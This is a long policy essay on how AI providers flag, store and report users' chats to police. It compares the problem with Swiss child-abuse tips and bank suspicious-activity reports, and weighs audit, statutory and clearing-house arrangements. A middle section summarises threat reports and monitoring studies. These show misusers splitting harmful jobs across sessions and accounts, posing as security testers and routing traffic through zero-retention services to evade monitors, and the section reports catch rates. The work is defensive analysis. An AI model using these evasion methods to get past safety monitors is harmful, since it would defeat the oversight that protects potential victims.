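In 2022 the Swiss federal police received 12,737 reports. About 71% were unusable because the police couldn't identify the content as illegal under Swiss law. Most of these showed adults who looked young, or pictures in the style of a modelling contest. Another 6% were unusable for technical reasons, for example because the police couldn't identify the suspect. The federal police say they passed about 20% to the cantons, which run the investigations, but the annual counts in the same document give 16%.

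That was an improvement on 2018, when the police passed on about 7% of the reports. An older Swissinfo article, *US apps send thousands of private photos to Swiss police*, describes a year in which about 10% of 9,000 pictures were criminal and the rest were ordinary photographs, such as families at the beach. Other countries get different results from the same American system. Germany's federal police judged roughly half of the reports they received in 2024 to be relevant under criminal law.

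Swiss police had a much higher success rate with more targeted work, in which they monitor file-sharing networks for people who offer or download abuse material. In 2022 this produced 154 reports and 120 criminal proceedings, and in seven cases investigators found that the suspect had also abused children and produced material. A higher success rate is to be expected, because the police had already seen an illegal file and traced the person offering it before they sent a report. However, the method finds only people who use those networks.

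Reports can still be valuable when their precision is low. World Radio Switzerland's *US NGO discovers Swiss child abuse cases* describes a former childcare worker, suspected of abusing at least 15 young children, who was exposed only by a tip from the United States. A supporter of reporting could reasonably say that this one case justified many wasted hours, particularly since police can check most pictures without visiting anyone's home.

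False alarms about violence are harder to dismiss without contacting the user, because there is no picture to check. Raw violence triggers would therefore probably have lower precision than the Swiss reports. Referrals that trained staff have reviewed might have higher precision, because a company that reports an image under the American rule doesn't have to decide whether the sender is a threat to anyone. The Swiss figures are a good reason not to forward triggers automatically, but they don't show how precise OpenAI's referrals are.

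### Predicting an attack from words

Research on threat assessment gives some support to people who want companies to pay attention to what users type. In 2002 the US Secret Service and the Department of Education published a study of 37 school attacks. In about four out of five, someone else knew beforehand that the attacker was considering or planning it. Specialists call this leakage. Fewer than one in five attackers had directly threatened their target.

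The study started with attackers and looked back at what they had said. This provides some evidence about sensitivity, since a system that noticed leakage could have caught many of them. But we can't estimate precision from it, because the researchers didn't count the students who said similar things and never hurt anybody. After an attack such as Tumbler Ridge, the attacker's chats likewise look like an obvious warning because nobody publishes the equally violent chats of people who did nothing.

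By contrast, some research starts with threats and checks whether they were carried out. Dewey Cornell, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, and his colleagues have done this in American schools and found that students carried out very few of their threats. But the schools had stepped in, sometimes with counselling or by warning the intended victim, so some of those students might have attacked if nobody had acted.

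The same problem affects police referrals. If officers visit r.lindqvist and Daniel Reyes stays alive, either the visit prevented a murder or there was never going to be one. The provider can find out whether the police discovered a weapon or a written plan, but it often can't find out whether it was right about the danger.

Threat assessors also consider whether the person has a weapon, has a grievance against someone in particular, has followed the target or has recently lost a job or a relationship. A reviewer at an AI company knows only what the user has typed. People may be franker with a chatbot than with a classmate, which would make their words better evidence, or they may use it to write fantasies they would never say aloud, which would make their words weaker evidence. The school studies don't show which effect is larger, so their rates shouldn't go into the formula either.

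### What providers would have to publish

A provider could replace most of the invented numbers in the example with real ones, without releasing a single chat:

- *Flags and people.* The number of prompts flagged, the number of separate accounts behind them and the total number of active accounts, for each category, language and guardrail version.
- *A second look at a random sample of flags.* Independent reviewers would sort them into text that doesn't belong in the category, text that belongs there but shows no sign of danger, and text that does suggest danger.
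- *The reviewers' own error rate.* The provider could slip cases with known answers into their queue and count how many they get wrong.
- *What came of each referral.* Six months later, the police may have found evidence of a plan, found nothing, or still be investigating.
- *Known misses.* After an attack, the provider would state whether the attacker had an account and whether it had triggered a guardrail.

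Sensitivity is the hardest rate to measure. If one user in a million is dangerous, a random sample of a million users would contain about one. The provider could review more of the accounts that scored just below the threshold, but that would still miss dangerous users whose chats looked innocent. Counting known misses helps, although attackers who make the news are a small and unusual group.

Referrals are few enough to follow up individually. If the police found evidence of a plan in 15 of 200 referrals, the long-run rate would probably lie between about 4% and 12%. That range is wide, but it would rule out the claims that nearly all referrals are justified and that almost none are.

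The provider can't collect those outcomes alone. The Swiss federal police don't know exactly how many prosecutions followed from the child-abuse reports they passed to the cantons, even though they belong to the same country's police system. An American company that refers a user in Sweden through the FBI is even further removed, so it would need an agreement with each police force to learn what officers found.

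## How much misuse goes unseen when prompts are not stored

Guardrails flag some harmless users and miss some dangerous ones, and the argument for storing prompts rests largely on the misses. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that some misuse shows up only across many requests, sessions or accounts. According to OpenAI, harmful intentions often become clear only when "multiple interactions are viewed together". Anthropic argues that checking each interaction and immediately discarding it is "not sufficient". Neither company estimates in its announcement how much misuse that method misses.

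Whether a guardrail needs storage depends on how the misuser spreads the work:

- *Within one conversation.* Apps usually resend the earlier messages with each new one, so a guardrail can read the whole conversation without storing it.
- *Over several conversations on one account.* The guardrail needs some memory of the earlier conversations.
- *Over several accounts.* The guardrail also needs a way to tell that the accounts belong together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) warns that merging unrelated requests can make harmless ones look dangerous.

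Monitors do well in the first situation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 of them on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work, many of them simulated. In some, the user had split a harmful job into innocent-looking requests within a single conversation. The better monitors gave a harmful transcript a higher score than a harmless one about 95% of the time. They were much worse at raising the alarm at the right moment, after the agent had started doing harm but before it had finished. Still, a provider could run such a monitor without keeping anything after the conversation ends, so the case for storage depends on the other two situations.

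### What the threat reports reveal

Most of the public evidence about real misuse comes from the providers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes one operation in detail, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers dozens of actors the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table shows what the reports disclose about four campaigns.

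| Campaign | How Anthropic noticed | How long it ran | Accounts | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored espionage against about 30 organisations (2025) | The attack went on for long enough to trigger detection | Several days at least; start date not stated | Not stated | Unclear whether content or the volume of requests |
| Chinese-speaking operators targeting roughly 50 organisations (2026) | Not stated | At least a month | Not stated | Not stated |
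| A French-speaking hacktivist attacking European political parties and media (2026) | Not stated | A month | Stolen keys; number not stated | Not stated |
| One person in Bangladesh mass-producing fake political news (2026) | An internal investigation | Not stated | 29 | Not stated |

The missing facts would show whether storing prompts made the difference. In the 2025 case, the operators passed their work off as defensive security testing, and each task looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic spotted the activity in mid-September and spent ten days mapping it. But Claude was also performing several operations per second, faster than any human could, and a provider can see that from request counts without reading any prompts.

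The operation against roughly 50 organisations has become the standard example, and Pogorelec cites it to explain why Anthropic built Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. It illustrates the problem well because the attackers carried stolen logins from one session to the next, but Anthropic doesn't say it caught them by comparing sessions.

Other cases in the Anthropic report support the claim more directly. A Chinese app studio used Claude to pose as more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps and talk to at least 25,000 real users in two weeks. Each chat looked like one from an ordinary companion app, and the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange". Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but the safeguards did less well when the developer broke the work into smaller sessions.

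Several investigations began in other ways, though. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a single request for help with a grant application about making a virus more transmissible, which led investigators to a platform giving dozens of researchers covert access to Claude. A tip from an outside research project exposed a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and a tip from OpenAI exposed a network of fake grassroots posts in Kenya. Anthropic looks for irregular patterns in account metadata as well as in content to find companies copying Claude's abilities.

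The virus case is also the best published evidence that zero data retention can hide misuse. The platform sent its traffic through a zero-retention service, which hid the content. Its developers used other Claude accounts outside that service, where they described academic researchers as customers who were sensitive to Claude's refusals. After Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, the platform's users kept reaching Claude through zero-retention partners. Anthropic doesn't say how much it couldn't see.

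Like other threat reports, these cover only cases that the company caught and chose to publish, so they don't give a rate of misuse. Anthropic says that the 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse". Only one of them, a case of copying, involved Fable or Mythos, the models that the 30-day rule covers. Those models' stronger guardrails may have discouraged misusers, or their misuse may have gone unnoticed.

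### Monitors with and without a memory

Experiments can measure missed misuse because the researchers know which requests are attacks. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) had AI agents produce the parts of a phishing kit or a petrol bomb in separate sessions. Splitting the job across sessions worked 37.4% of the time, compared with 18.7% for asking for everything in one prompt, though two of the nine models tested showed no meaningful increase.

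They then compared three monitors on 336 scenarios, some attacks and some harmless. The first checked each session separately. The second picked out the 20 most suspicious messages from all of a user's sessions and checked those together. The third, Magnet, kept no text between sessions. After each session, it updated a yes/no list of the harmful things the user had obtained so far, such as a form that captures passwords, and raised an alert once the list covered enough of a known attack.

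Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, studied attacks spread over many accounts. They took 50 hacking exercises, had an AI supervisor divide each one among several agents, and hid the resulting activity in ordinary traffic from coding agents and web chats. A standard monitor scored one conversation at a time, while theirs grouped similar requests from different accounts and passed suspicious groups to a language model for closer review.

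| How the attack was split | What the monitor could use | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across sessions | One session at a time | 44.6% | 3.8% of alerts |
| Across sessions | The 20 most suspicious messages | 72.0% | 5.5% of alerts |
| Across sessions | A running yes/no list | 75.0% | About 5% of alerts |
| Across accounts, with 10 times as much harmless traffic | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% of harmless conversations |
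| Across accounts, with 10 times as much harmless traffic | Related conversations from all accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% of harmless conversations |
| Across accounts, with 100 times as much harmless traffic | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% of harmless conversations |
| Across accounts, with 100 times as much harmless traffic | Related conversations from all accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% of harmless conversations |

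Memory helped every time, so OpenAI and Anthropic are right that it can catch more, but how much more is uncertain. The gain was about 30 percentage points in one study and roughly 6 to 12 in the other. In a separate test by Brown and colleagues, the standard monitor caught only about 20% of the split attacks. Monitors without memory missed between a quarter and four-fifths of the attacks, depending on the test.

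Those are shares of attacks that researchers deliberately split up, so they don't measure how many real misusers do this. Detecting a poisoner who types the whole plan into one chat doesn't require a cross-session monitor. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) makes the same point about its own experiments and adds that estimating the real frequency would require production logs that outside researchers don't have.

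The false alarms would also be a serious problem at scale. At a rate of 1.47%, a service that handled a million harmless conversations a day would mistakenly refuse 14,700 of them. That rate is about 30 times the share of queries that Anthropic's weapons classifier flagged in live traffic, although the two figures measure slightly different things. Brown and colleagues found that their monitor's advantage narrows when the harmless traffic grows very large, and a real service would have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each one that belongs to an attack.

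Six testers who fully understood how the monitor worked spent two months attacking it, and one result was better than Brown and colleagues expected. They had built the monitor to catch split-up hacking, but it also caught ordinary jailbreak attempts, because people trying to get past a guardrail tend to reuse variations of the same prompt in different sessions and accounts.

### What a summary catches without the text

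The most useful finding for the privacy debate is that Magnet's list did about as well as the monitor that looked back at users' messages. The list's lead of three percentage points is too small to mean much, since it amounts to about five attacks if half of the 336 scenarios were attacks. But on this evidence, a provider could get most of the benefit of memory by storing a few yes/no answers per user. A leak of those answers would expose much less than a leak of a month of transcripts.

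The test conditions were favourable because experts had listed the parts of each attack in advance, and such a list can't be used to detect a plan that nobody thought of. Isak and Dressman also assumed that each attacker kept to one user ID, which the person with 29 accounts in Bangladesh did not. The list is itself sensitive, since an entry such as "Has obtained a password-capturing form" is damaging to store about a web developer.

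Simple safety signals would probably have drawn attention to several of the real operations:

- A group of weapons engineers in Yemen divided their work among many sessions, but Anthropic's safeguards still blocked many of the requests. A count of triggers on each account would have shown a run of them.
- The dating apps sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Volume alone wouldn't prove deception, since an honest companion app can be busy too, but it would give the provider a reason to look.
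- Alibaba's campaign to copy Claude's reasoning peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, which is hard to miss in any log of account activity.

Signals would have been much weaker against a Russian procurement manager who used Claude to source goods for military customers. The requests were for price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches, which Anthropic describes as "individually mundane", so stored labels would presumably have been blank. The investigators also relied on text to identify people. Iranian propagandists, for example, hid their locations with foreign phone numbers but named their own institutions in their chats.

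The poisoner from the earlier examples is an intermediate case. The insulin question would leave a label, but the questions about post-mortems and Daniel Reyes's shifts would not. An expert could add "lethal dose", "detection after death" and "victim's movements" to a list like Magnet's, but a crime novelist's questions would also match all three.

### Zero days, 30 days and two years

The next table compares four durations, three from the Anthropic report and one invented, with the retention periods in dispute. It shows how much of the activity a provider could still read on the last day.

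| Activity | Length | Nothing stored | 30 days | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals attacking companies with one stolen key | About three weeks | The current conversation | All of it | All of it |
| The hacktivist's campaign | A month | The current conversation | Nearly all of it | All of it |
| Alibaba's copying campaign | May to July, as far as Anthropic observed | The current conversation | About a third | All of it |
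| A poisoner who asks one question every six weeks | Several months | The current question | The current question | All of it |

A provider can recognise a campaign from only part of it, and one day of Alibaba's traffic would have been enough. How long prompts need to be stored depends more on the gap between revealing requests than on the length of the campaign, and that gap may be a few seconds when software sends the requests. For much of the automated hacking and copying in these reports, storing prompts for a few days might therefore work nearly as well as storing them for 30 days.

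The case for longer storage rests on people like a would-be poisoner who spreads questions out over time, but nobody like that appears among the campaigns described above. Such people may be rare, or providers may miss them because records of the first question are deleted before the second arrives. Published cases can't show which explanation is right.

Keeping thirty days of text also lets investigators ask new questions about past activity. Anthropic recently searched a month of activity linked to institutions in what it calls adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could have had harmful uses. Investigators working from a running list could have answered only the questions already on it.

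There is much less evidence for keeping text for two years. Anthropic keeps it that long only if its systems have flagged it as a violation, and when misuse is split into separate pieces, the pieces tend not to be flagged. The longer period therefore does little for the problem the companies describe. It might help recognise an actor who returns, but the operator of the virus researchers' platform returned within days.

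### A test that would settle it

A provider that already stores a month of traffic could run three monitors on it side by side:

1. The first would forget each conversation as soon as it ended.
2. The second would keep labels, request counts and a running list, but no text.
3. The third would read the full text over windows of one day, one week and 30 days.

Each of the three monitors would have to produce the same number of alerts, so that none could catch more misuse just by raising more alerts. Reviewers who didn't know which monitor had raised an alert would decide whether the misuse was real. Alerts on live traffic can't show misuse that all three monitors miss, so testers would also plant simulated campaigns, some lasting an afternoon and others several weeks, on one account or many.

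Providers would have little reason to store ordinary users' prompts for this purpose if the second monitor detected nearly everything that the third did. If the third detected many serious cases that the others missed, opponents of storage could no longer rely on doubts about whether it works and would have to base their objection on the harm to privacy. The one-day and one-week results would show whether 30 days is the right storage period.

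Anthropic has suitable traffic for its Fable models, and outside assessors could run the comparison on Anthropic's systems without removing any chats. The comparison would exclude customers with zero data retention, which would weaken it if misusers seek out services that don't store chats.

In the meantime, providers could add four facts to every case in their threat reports: the date of the first harmful request, the date of the first trigger, the number of accounts, and the kind of record that led investigators to the culprit. Anthropic presumably knows most of these for the operation against roughly 50 organisations, its best-known example. Publishing them would show whether that case supports its argument.

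## Arrangements that would divide access among the parties

Companies and lawmakers have to write rules for trigger records even though nobody has yet run that comparison. The published proposals differ mainly in who would decide what happens to a flagged user. Some leave the decision to the provider, some would set the terms by statute, and some would create a new body between the providers and the police.

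### What people have proposed

In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, Robert Diab, a law professor in British Columbia, would leave the decision to report with the provider. He argues that a bank reports a transaction that has already taken place, while a chatbot company would have to predict violence from "fragments of language". He wants Canadian governments to negotiate voluntary agreements with the big providers and bring in more mental-health and police expertise. His model is the assurances that OpenAI's Sam Altman gave Canada's AI minister in March 2026, which included reviewing past cases again under the company's new criteria.

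The NYU Center on Tech Policy's *Between 988 and 911* proposes a limited statutory duty for providers. They would have to write, disclose and follow a policy on violent users. After human review, they would have to refer credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence to the authorities. They would decide for themselves how to handle worrying but lawful chats, and might direct some users to 988, the American crisis line. They would have no general duty to monitor.

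The word "specific" makes this test narrower than OpenAI's current one, which a user can meet without mentioning a target, a means or a time. The narrower test might not have covered Van Rootselaar's first account. Soon after the shooting, the law professor Emily Laidlaw told the Lethbridge Herald (2026) that Parliament could set a baseline for reporting, but that it probably wouldn't differ much from the policy OpenAI said it already had.

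Others would start with a regulator. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* points out that no Canadian authority knew about OpenAI's procedures or had the power to examine them. Bill C-34 would partly address this, but its definition of a chatbot service covers only publicly accessible systems that can simulate a lasting human-like relationship, which would exclude a bank's internal assistant.

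de Mello Barreto (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, considers making providers keep certain records, as American banks must. The duty would concern catastrophic misuse, such as building biological weapons or attacking critical infrastructure, so it wouldn't reach the insulin question. The paper suggests several safeguards:

- Software would scan only for indicators that the law had defined in advance.
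- Providers could not send unflagged conversations to the government in bulk.
- They would delete the records after a set period unless a warrant preserved them.
- The police could not use the records for other crimes that they happened to find.
- An independent board would watch for the system's gradual expansion, and people whose data was misused could sue.

Other proposals would collect reports about AI systems rather than about users. Robusto (2025), in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, asks Congress to set up a voluntary national hub for reports of AI failures and harms. Reports to the hub could show that a guardrail keeps missing questions about poison, but the hub would not decide whether anybody should visit r.lindqvist.

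### How a bank reports a customer

Several of these authors borrow from the suspicious activity report, or SAR, which American banks file about customers. Suppose a café owner in Ohio pays in $9,500 in cash on three days running. According to eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, the federal government's online text of the rule, the bank would proceed as follows:

1. *Threshold.* The bank must report activity of $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that the customer is evading a reporting rule, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. On the last ground, it must first examine the facts and find no reasonable explanation. Banks report cash transactions above $10,000 a day automatically, so the café owner seems to be staying just under that limit.
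2. *Recipient.* The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. The bank has 30 days from first noticing the facts, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. If the matter is urgent, it must also phone the police immediately.
3. *Secrecy.* The bank may not tell the café owner about the report, and must refuse to produce it even under a subpoena in a lawsuit. Officials who see it are bound by a similar rule.
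4. *Protection.* The bank and its staff are shielded from liability for making the report and for not telling the customer.
5. *Retention.* The bank keeps the report and its supporting documents for five years, and must give the documents to law enforcement agencies on request.

The café owner may have an innocent reason, such as an insurance policy that covers only $10,000 of cash on the premises. The rule doesn't require anyone to tell the owner about the report later, even if investigators never look at it.

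### Millions of reports, and how many get used

FinCEN received 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million in 2022. It also received 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions. About 464 agencies can search the database, and officials ran 63.9 million searches that year.

Critics and defenders of the system cite very different figures. Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Congress in May 2026 that 28.7 million reports had led to only 275 investigations. Anthony (2026) put the cost of compliance at $59 billion. But most of the 28.7 million were cash reports, which banks file whether or not they suspect anything. The Cato Institute (2026) elsewhere attributes the 275 investigations to a single agency, the IRS's criminal investigation division, and other agencies, including the FBI, also use the reports.

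The Bank Policy Institute, a group that large banks support, has a better figure for SARs. It found that law enforcement followed up on about 4% of more than 640,000 SARs filed in 2017. Banks want to file fewer reports, so the group has an interest in a low number. The figure also doesn't count other uses of the reports.

According to FinCEN, 88.6% of the cases that tax investigators opened in 2025 had at least one bank filing about the main suspect, but only 11.7% began with a filing. Investigators seem to use the filings mainly to look up people they already suspect, and much less often to start new cases.

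An archive of trigger records would probably be used the same way. Legislators might create it to prevent school shootings, and detectives would then search it for suspects in burglaries and divorce-related assaults. These searches might solve some crimes, but people would have accepted the reporting for a different purpose, and the police would have a reason to want every record kept.

*Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that police agencies largely didn't record what they did with the bank reports, so nobody knows exactly how useful the reports are. FinCEN therefore couldn't tell banks which reports had helped, which left banks little reason to stop filing useless ones. The Justice Department has since surveyed its agencies and added statistics to its annual report.

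Fixed thresholds also cause trouble, because inflation pushes more transactions over them. The $10,000 threshold for cash reports dates from 1972 and has never been adjusted for inflation. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) calculated that the equivalent in 2023 was about $72,880, and that a threshold at that level would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% a year. From 2014 to 2023, law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's portal to open about 5.4% of the cash reports filed in those years.

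Raising a dollar threshold reduces reports based on suspicion less than it reduces cash reports. According to a FinCEN analysis cited by GAO, doubling both thresholds would have reduced cash reports by 65% in 2018, but suspicious activity reports by only 21%. A threat in a chat has no dollar value, so a law on AI referrals would have to control their number through the wording of the test and the quality of the review.

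The bank system may soon change. In June, the House Financial Services Committee (2026) urged FinCEN to concentrate SARs on "truly high-risk behavior". In October, *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) reported continuing disagreement over whether FinCEN's proposed overhaul would make supervision smarter or weaker.

### What to copy from the banks

The duty to look for an innocent explanation before reporting is worth copying, and so is the phone call in urgent cases. A single recipient for reports also helps, because a provider in California shouldn't have to work out which police force covers a village in British Columbia. Some legal protection for the person who reports makes sense, since a reviewer who fears a lawsuit whichever way a case goes will make worse decisions.

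But the protection for banks covers even careless reports. An AI provider should lose its protection if it sends the police a flag that nobody has read, or leaves out the part of the conversation that would clear the user. Otherwise it would face no penalty for over-reporting.

The ban on telling the customer serves a purpose during an investigation, because a launderer who hears about it will move the money. A permanent ban is much harder to defend when the subject is a nurse whom an investigator cleared the next morning. A law on AI referrals could delay notice to the user, perhaps by 90 days, and let a judge extend the delay.

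Five years is also too long to keep a report that turns out to be mistaken. The retention period should depend on the outcome of the case, and police should need a warrant to search the collection for anyone who interests them.

### Company policy with an outside audit

The least disruptive arrangement would leave retention and referrals to company policy and contracts, and add an auditor with the right to publish. The provider's reviewers would read flagged consumer chats, while business customers with the newer systems would hold and review the text themselves. The provider would choose how long to keep each layer of records, including flagged chats and scores, but would have to state the periods. The provider's authority would come from its terms of service and contracts, within the limits of privacy law.

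The auditor would check the promises. To test deletion, it could open some accounts, type prompts that trigger the guardrail, wait out the stated period and have the provider search for the prompts. It would also reread a sample of cases in which reviewers decided not to call the police, as well as those in which they did. For designs that run inside sealed hardware, it could inspect the software instead. Tetali argues that technical guarantees of this kind are stronger and easier to audit than a policy alone.

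Users would get little from this arrangement. They would learn of a warning or a ban and could appeal to the provider, but they might never hear about a referral. The auditor would report on patterns and would not reopen individual accounts. Data & Society's *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* calls for deadlines and human review when users complain about a chatbot's harmful responses. A provider could offer the same to people who complain about a flag.

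This arrangement is cheap and needs no legislation, so it could start within months. Its weakness is that the provider pays the auditor and can rewrite the policy. Appointing the auditor for a fixed term of several years would reduce the auditor's dependence on the provider. Families of victims would still object that the company decides whom to report, and consumers might object that banks negotiate their terms while everyone else has to accept the standard ones.

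### A statutory code

A statute could take the main choices away from the company. These terms are illustrations:

- The provider may keep unflagged text for 30 days at most, and need not keep it at all.
- When a reviewer dismisses a flag, the provider deletes the text and the score together within 30 days. If nobody reviews a flag, both go after 60 days.
- It keeps a confirmed case for one year, or longer if a court orders it.
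- It refers a user to the police once a human reviewer concludes that the user poses a credible danger to somebody's life. The referral includes the surrounding conversation and the chatbot's replies.
- It publishes the number of users flagged, reviewed and referred, and the number of referrals that proved mistaken.

Under a law, much the same people would see the records as under company policy, but the provider couldn't quietly change the rules. A regulator could inspect cases, and vetted researchers could study coded signals through the regulator. In a confirmed case, the law could also let a provider share a hashed identifier with other providers for up to a year.

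The user would hear about a confirmed flag within a week and about a referral after the 90-day delay. An appeal would go to a second reviewer and then to the regulator, and the provider would have to keep the text until the appeal ended. Canada's bill is weak on appeals. The contents list in the House of Commons of Canada text includes representations and reconsideration when a social media service takes down certain content, but the bill's chatbot division has no equivalent for a flagged user.

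Writing the test into law wouldn't make it easy to apply. Several American states now require chatbot companies to use "evidence-based methods" to detect suicidal thoughts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* warns that companies still have to work out when a user is expressing such thoughts, and that the safety duties increasingly conflict with privacy rules. Under a code on violence, companies would likewise have to work out what counts as "credible".

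Penalties matter as much as the wording, since fining companies for missing attackers would encourage them to over-report. The NYU proposal would avoid some of this by holding providers accountable for implementing their own policies in good faith. The regulator would then punish a company for leaving flags unread, but not for an honest misjudgement.

A code would cost more than an audit, since it needs a regulator and gives small companies another set of rules to follow. The Canadian bill provides for regulations on recovering costs, so the industry could have to pay. Providers would object to that and to publishing their mistakes. Civil-liberties groups would worry, with precedent to support them, that Parliament would postpone the deletion dates and lower the threshold after the next attack.

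### An independent clearing house

Diab also describes a compromise that some commentators favour, in which AI companies would send worrying cases to an independent commission staffed by trained threat assessors. Canada already has a similar system for banks, which report suspicious transactions to an agency called FINTRAC that decides whether to pass the information on.

If such a body existed for AI, a provider's reviewer would send it serious cases, each with the relevant conversation and a code in place of the user's name. Two assessors would read each case and could dismiss it, arrange an offer of help, or ask the provider for the name and contact the police. The clearing house would delete dismissed cases after 30 days and others after a year, and publish statistics from every provider in the same format. A statute would have to give it these powers, though companies could begin by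 sending cases voluntarily where privacy law allows.

The clearing house would tell users about a completed case after the same 90-day delay. They could appeal to a panel outside the organisation. If the panel found a mistake, the clearing house would notify everyone who had received the case, so the nurse wouldn't have to chase two police forces and three AI companies.

A body of this kind could also refer users to support, a milder response than a police visit. ThroughLine, a start-up hired by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, already directs users to crisis support when the companies flag them as at risk of self-harm or domestic violence. The Express Tribune (2026) reported in April that ThroughLine was considering doing the same for people drawn to violent extremism.

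Diab objects that the clearing house would still depend on companies scanning millions of private conversations, and would see only the same fragments as they do. He is right about the scanning, but his own account of Tumbler Ridge suggests that a clearing house could see more than the companies. The police had made several mental-health calls to Van Rootselaar's home and had seized guns there, which they returned after the lawful owner petitioned. OpenAI knew none of this. A clearing house that could ask the police about weapons would have had information from both the police and OpenAI.

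That power would be intrusive because it would let officials look into people who have committed no crime. The law could limit it to cases where both assessors already think the danger is credible, and could require a record of every query.

The workload looks manageable at first. If six providers each sent cases at the rate OpenAI sent them to the police in the third quarter of 2026, the clearing house would receive about 4,800 a year, or 13 a day. American banks and other financial businesses together file a thousand times as many suspicious activity reports (SARs). The Bank Policy Institute (2024) estimates that each SAR takes its large member banks 21.41 hours. If an AI case took as long to prepare, the six companies together would need nearly 60 full-time staff, which they could easily afford.

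A reporting duty with heavy fines could multiply those numbers. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management* (2025) simulates how authorities might handle reports about AI risks. It assumes that reports will probably exceed the capacity to investigate them, so the rule for choosing among them strongly affects the outcome. A clearing house that read cases in order of arrival might take days to reach an urgent one.

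A central collection would also be a target for leakers. American Banker's *Law enforcement needs better access to BSA reports, watchdog says* describes how journalists published details of big banks' suspicious activity reports after a leak from FinCEN. Privacy groups would cite that leak, and providers might object to giving an outside body records that could be used as evidence in lawsuits against them.

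A single national body also could not cover users in every country. The financial agencies deal with this through the Egmont Group, a network of 182 national units. FinCEN received 1,131 requests from foreign units in 2025 and answered nearly all of them. AI clearing houses could form a similar network, but each government would have to decide which other governments it trusted with a person's chats.

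### Who would see which layer

The table illustrates the three arrangements described above. "Policy" means company policy with an audit, "code" means the statutory code, and "house" means the clearing house. Entries without any of these labels apply to all three.

| Party | Content | Identified signal | Coded signal | Aggregate count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Own chats | Policy: if privacy law requires it; code and house: after any delay | Not needed | Published figures |
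| Business customer | Its own users' chats | Its own users | Its own users | Its own users |
| Provider's reviewers | Flagged chats, unless the customer holds the text | Consumer accounts | Business customers' users | All its services |
| Other providers | None | None | Policy: if terms and law allow; code: confirmed cases; house: a request to look | Published figures |
| Police | Referrals and warrants | Referrals and warrants | None | Published figures |
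| Auditor or regulator | A sample of cases | Only to investigate a complaint | A sample of cases | All providers it oversees |
| Clearing house, where one exists | Serious cases | Once it decides to act | Serious cases | All participating providers |
| Researchers | None by default | None | Policy: by invitation; code and house: if vetted | Published figures |

### A novelist, a banned user and a threat

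The following cases are invented, and assume that each arrangement works as intended.

r.lindqvist is writing a crime novel on a personal account and triggers the violence guardrail 40 times in a month. Under company policy, a reviewer reads some of the chats, sees that they are fiction and dismisses the flag. The company may still keep the guardrail score for years, and next month's chapters could trigger a review by someone else. If that reviewer bans the account, r.lindqvist can appeal only to the same company.

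Under the code, the score would be deleted along with the text, and r.lindqvist could appeal to a regulator. But if every trace of the dismissal were deleted, the next reviewer would have to start from nothing. If r.lindqvist agrees, the provider could keep a note for a few months that says "fiction, reviewed in November". A poisoner might pose as a novelist to get such a note, so someone should still read the next flag, though the note can affect how soon.

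With a clearing house, the provider should dismiss the case without passing it on. It would pass the case on only if it feared a penalty for dismissing it, and a public body would then hold a file of murder scenes under a code number.

Provider A bans a man after weeks of messages about shooting his former colleagues. He gave no date, and A's reviewers disagree about whether the danger is real. The next day, he opens an account with provider B using the same email address.

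Under company policy, B probably learns nothing, because A's terms may not let it tell B about the ban. If the reviewers decide against a referral, the matter ends there. Under the code, A could send B a hashed email address only if a reviewer had confirmed the danger, and A's reviewers can't agree on whether the danger is real.

The clearing house is most useful here. A can send it the case without deciding whether to call the police, and the assessors can find out whether the man owns a gun. They could ask B to review the account's triggers promptly, without telling B why. If they conclude that he was only venting, they tell B, which stops the prompt reviews. If he had used a new email address, a new phone number and somebody else's card, none of the three arrangements would have connected the accounts.

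In the threat case, a user on a personal account writes that Daniel Reyes is coming to dinner at eight, that the insulin is in the fridge, and that nobody will suspect anything. A reviewer sees the flag at 18:10.

Under all three arrangements, the provider should phone the police within minutes. Company policy permits this call, and the code requires it. With a clearing house, the provider should still call first and file the case afterwards, as a bank does with an urgent suspicious activity report, because Reyes needs help before the assessors meet in the morning.

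If the same message came through the Swedish company's app and that company held the text, only that company could give the police a name and the details, and only if someone there was awake to read the alert. Under any of the arrangements, the contract should therefore either require a business customer to name someone who will answer the phone at night or let the provider open the text of an alert about an immediate danger to life.

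The arrangements also differ in what happens after the police visit. Suppose officers find no insulin, and the user turns out to have been testing a scene for a play. Under company policy, the provider might never learn that it was wrong. The code would require the provider to ask the police for the outcome, add the case to its published count of mistakes and delete its copy of the record. A clearing house could send a correction to everyone who received the record. Under all three, the police would still have their own report of the visit.
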